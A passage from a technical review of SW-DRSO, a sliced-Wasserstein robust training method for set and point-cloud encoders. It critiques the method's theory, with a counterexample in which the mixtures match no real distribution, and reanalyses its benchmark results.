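5. Hold the weights fixed and update the model to reduce ℓ(v_S, y) + α ℓ(v̄, y).

The number α sets the importance of the robust term. Step 4 is projected gradient ascent. Suppose there are four neighbours, the gradient with respect to their weights is (4, 1, 1, 0) and the step size is 0.1. The gradient step moves the weights from 0.25 each to (0.65, 0.35, 0.35, 0.25), which add up to 1.6. The projection subtracts 0.15 from each to bring the total back to 1, giving (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). The neighbour that raises the loss most now has half of the total weight.

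This search is easy because it involves only K numbers. Chen and colleagues used K between 4 and 16, two or four ascent steps, and α between 0.1 and 1. The mixing happens only in training, so the model predicts as fast as it would after ordinary training.

### Mixtures that no collection can produce

Chen and colleagues claim that each mixture v̄ is the vector of some "virtual" collection inside the ball. They describe this collection as a barycentre, a distribution that minimises the weighted average of squared sliced distances to the neighbours. On one line, the averaged values always belong to a real distribution because, as Bonet and colleagues note, any increasing list of quantiles describes a distribution, and an average of increasing lists is increasing. With several lines, there may be no single distribution that matches the averages on every line.

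Take the collections {(1, 0), (−1, 0)} and {(0, 1), (0, −1)}, and mix their sorted projections in equal parts:

| Line | First collection | Second collection | Mixture | Mean square of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Vertical | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rising diagonal | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Falling diagonal | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.5 |

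By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance of a point from the origin is the sum of its squared projections onto any two perpendicular lines. So for any collection, the mean squared projections onto two perpendicular lines have the same sum whichever pair is chosen. Here the axes give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the diagonals give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no collection, or distribution of any kind, has these four sets of projections.

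The example is a rotated and rescaled version of one that Park and Slepčev use to show that two distributions may have no path between them whose length equals their sliced distance. In their proof, Chen and colleagues find the best average on each line separately, then assume that a single distribution has all these averages as its projections. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) warns that such a distribution need not exist.

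*An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of barycentre for this reason. A sliced barycentre is the best choice among actual distributions. A Radon barycentre is made by averaging on each line and then reconstructing a distribution from the averages, much as a medical scanner reconstructs an image from X-ray projections. *Sliced Wasserstein Barycenters* (2026) does this for images, using 96 projection angles. The reconstruction matches the averages only approximately, and the last steps set negative values to zero and rescale the total. SW-DRSO uses the averages directly, without reconstructing a distribution.

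The contradiction requires more lines than dimensions. With at most d independent lines, one can choose an element's projections freely and solve for its position, so every mixture corresponds to some collection of feature vectors. Chen and colleagues used 32 lines with 128 features in three of their four tasks, so impossible mixtures do not arise there, though the feature vectors may not belong to any actual user or word. For point clouds they used 256 lines, so a mixture may be impossible for any collection to produce. Training on impossible mixtures does not necessarily hurt the model, but a low loss on them is not evidence that the model is protected against real damage.

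### What the mixtures leave out

A more serious limitation is that the mixtures cover very little of the ball. With K = 4, they fill a region of at most three dimensions, while the vectors have 4,096 entries (32 lines with 128 values each).

The missing part includes the damage that motivates the method, such as stray points, because the neighbours are all clean training collections and the search can only mix their vectors. Suppose that on some line the largest projections of the four neighbours lie between 0.8 and 1. The largest projection in every mixture then lies in the same range, so no choice of weights can imitate a stray point at 3, which would raise it to 3.

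Chen and colleagues prove that the worst mixture has at least as high a loss as the worst single neighbour, since a mixture can put all its weight on one neighbour. But this result gives no upper bound on the loss over the ball, so SW-DRSO does not provide the kind of certificate that duality gives when each search finds its true maximum.

The algorithm and appendices also do not require neighbours to have the same label as S, and the loss of the mixture always uses the label of S. If a stool is among the neighbours of a chair, the search can put all the weight on the stool. The loss of the mixture then trains the model to classify the stool's vector as a chair, while the ordinary loss trains it to classify the same vector as a stool. A small radius and a small α limit this conflict, but it may be common. Suppose a batch contains 64 images spread as evenly as possible over 45 classes. Each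 image then shares its class with at most one other, while the image experiment allowed up to 16 neighbours. Unless the radius excludes them, most neighbours must come from other classes.

The mixture may also stay close to the plain average of the neighbours, because it takes only two or four small steps from equal weights. The robust term would then be more like a smoothing penalty on different predictions for similar collections than a search for the worst case. Chen and colleagues did not test fixed equal weights, which would have separated the two effects.

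### Tests on corrupted collections

Chen and colleagues tested SW-DRSO on four tasks: retrieving similar groups in social networks, classifying point clouds, finding words that belong to a topic, and classifying satellite and aerial images from patches. Half of the validation and test samples were clean, 30% had about 10% of their elements or area corrupted, and 20% had about 40% corrupted. In groups and topics, the corruption deleted, added or replaced random elements. In point clouds, it replaced points with random ones from the box around the object. The main results are averages over five runs.

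The corruption was random, so the tests measure typical damage instead of the worst case. Chen and colleagues trained on clean data but tuned the settings on validation data with the same corruption, so the tuning could favour settings that suit this corruption.

On LiveJ, a social-network dataset, the measure is Recall@10, the percentage of the correct groups that appear among the first ten results:

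| Training method | Overall | Clean | Severe corruption | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, same encoder | 72.58 | 73.45 | 70.96 | – |
| SW-DRSO | 74.86 | 75.64 | 73.25 | 15.6 |
| Neighbours by Wasserstein distance | 74.72 | 75.32 | 73.10 | 17.5 |
| Neighbours by Kullback–Leibler divergence | 74.45 | 74.92 | 73.87 | 14.2 |
| Sinkhorn for encoder and neighbours | 74.81 | 75.52 | 73.20 | 21.5 |
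| Worst single neighbour, no mixing | 74.45 | 75.18 | 73.27 | 18.4 |

SW-DRSO beats ordinary training by 2.2 points on clean data and by 2.3 under severe corruption. It therefore improves retrieval generally but barely reduces the effect of corruption. Scores fall by 2.5 points from clean data to severe corruption with ordinary training, and by 2.4 with SW-DRSO. The Kullback–Leibler variant loses only 1.05 points, trains faster and has the best score under severe corruption, though it is slightly worse on clean data.

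Most of the gain does not depend on mixing. Using the worst single neighbour raises the overall score by 1.87 points, compared with 2.28 with mixtures. Using random vectors from the batch instead of mixtures raises it by only 0.34 points, so choosing nearby collections matters.

The differences among the robust variants are too small to rank them with confidence, and Chen and colleagues give no standard deviations for these comparisons. The Wasserstein variant's reported overall score of 74.72 is also inconsistent with its clean, mild and severe scores, which average 74.54 when weighted by their shares of the data. This discrepancy is larger than the reported gap between the Wasserstein variant and SW-DRSO.

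On ModelNet40, the collection of point clouds used earlier, the closest comparison is PSWE, an existing method that also pools elements by sliced Wasserstein embedding but has no robust term:

| Accuracy | Clean | Mild corruption | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 84.85% | 83.96% | 63.97% |
| PSWE | 84.51% | 84.38% | 69.65% |
| SW-DRSO | 86.32% | 85.68% | 69.99% |

The advantage over PSWE shrinks from 1.8 points on clean clouds to 0.3 under severe corruption, where both methods have standard deviations of about 2.8 points. Switching from mean pooling to PSWE improves accuracy under severe corruption by 5.7 points. On this task, the sorted projections seem to contribute far more to robustness than the search for bad mixtures.

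Chen and colleagues report the severe result as statistically significant under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 95% confidence level. This test compares paired results, so it can detect a small difference that recurs in every run. But if the pairs are the five runs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%. A one-sided test could reach the 5% level, but only if SW-DRSO did better in all five runs.

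The topic task gives the best evidence for the method. On its largest dataset, SW-DRSO raised overall AUC, a measure of ranking quality, from PSWE's 84.7% to 88.5%, with standard deviations of about 1.5 points. Under severe corruption, AUC rose from 82.2% to 86.6%, so the gain was larger on damaged inputs than on clean ones. On image patches, SW-DRSO scored 53.0% overall, about the same as the best competitor's 53.1%, and severe corruption cut its accuracy from 60.3% to 31.9%.

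### What the comparisons test

The methods in the Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler rows differ only in the distance they use to select neighbours, so these rows do not compare different forms of distributionally robust optimisation. All the methods then mix the neighbours' vectors and adjust the weights in the same way. None moves individual elements or uses a multiplier λ to share one budget across collections. The table therefore does not show how SW-DRSO compares with the dual method, whose search needs no matching when the loss is permutation-invariant.

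The timing comparison also uses small collections, which average about ten elements. At that size, exact matching takes only about three times as many steps as sorting along 32 lines. For a ModelNet point cloud, exact matching takes about 4,000 times as many steps as sorting along 256 lines, but Chen and colleagues report no training times for these clouds.

They tried a direct search that samples corrupted collections and trains on those with high loss. On LiveJ, it reached an overall Recall@10 of 69.45 with two rounds of sampling and 71.13 with ten, and took up to 27.4 minutes per epoch. Both scores are below the 72.58 of ordinary training, which is surprising because the test corruptions are also random. Training on high-loss candidates may favour collections so badly damaged that their original label no longer fits. The comparison omits a simpler alternative, training on randomly corrupted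 collections without selecting for high loss.

The effect of the robust term also depends heavily on the encoder. With the sliced encoder, the score on LiveJ reaches 74.86. With Amir and Dym's Fourier version, the robust term raises Recall@10 from 64.19 to 68.45. With FSPool, which sorts each feature separately and learns how to weight the sorted values, the score barely changes, from 67.75 to 67.81. Chen and colleagues therefore present SW-DRSO as a method for sliced encoders, not as one that can be added to any model of collections.
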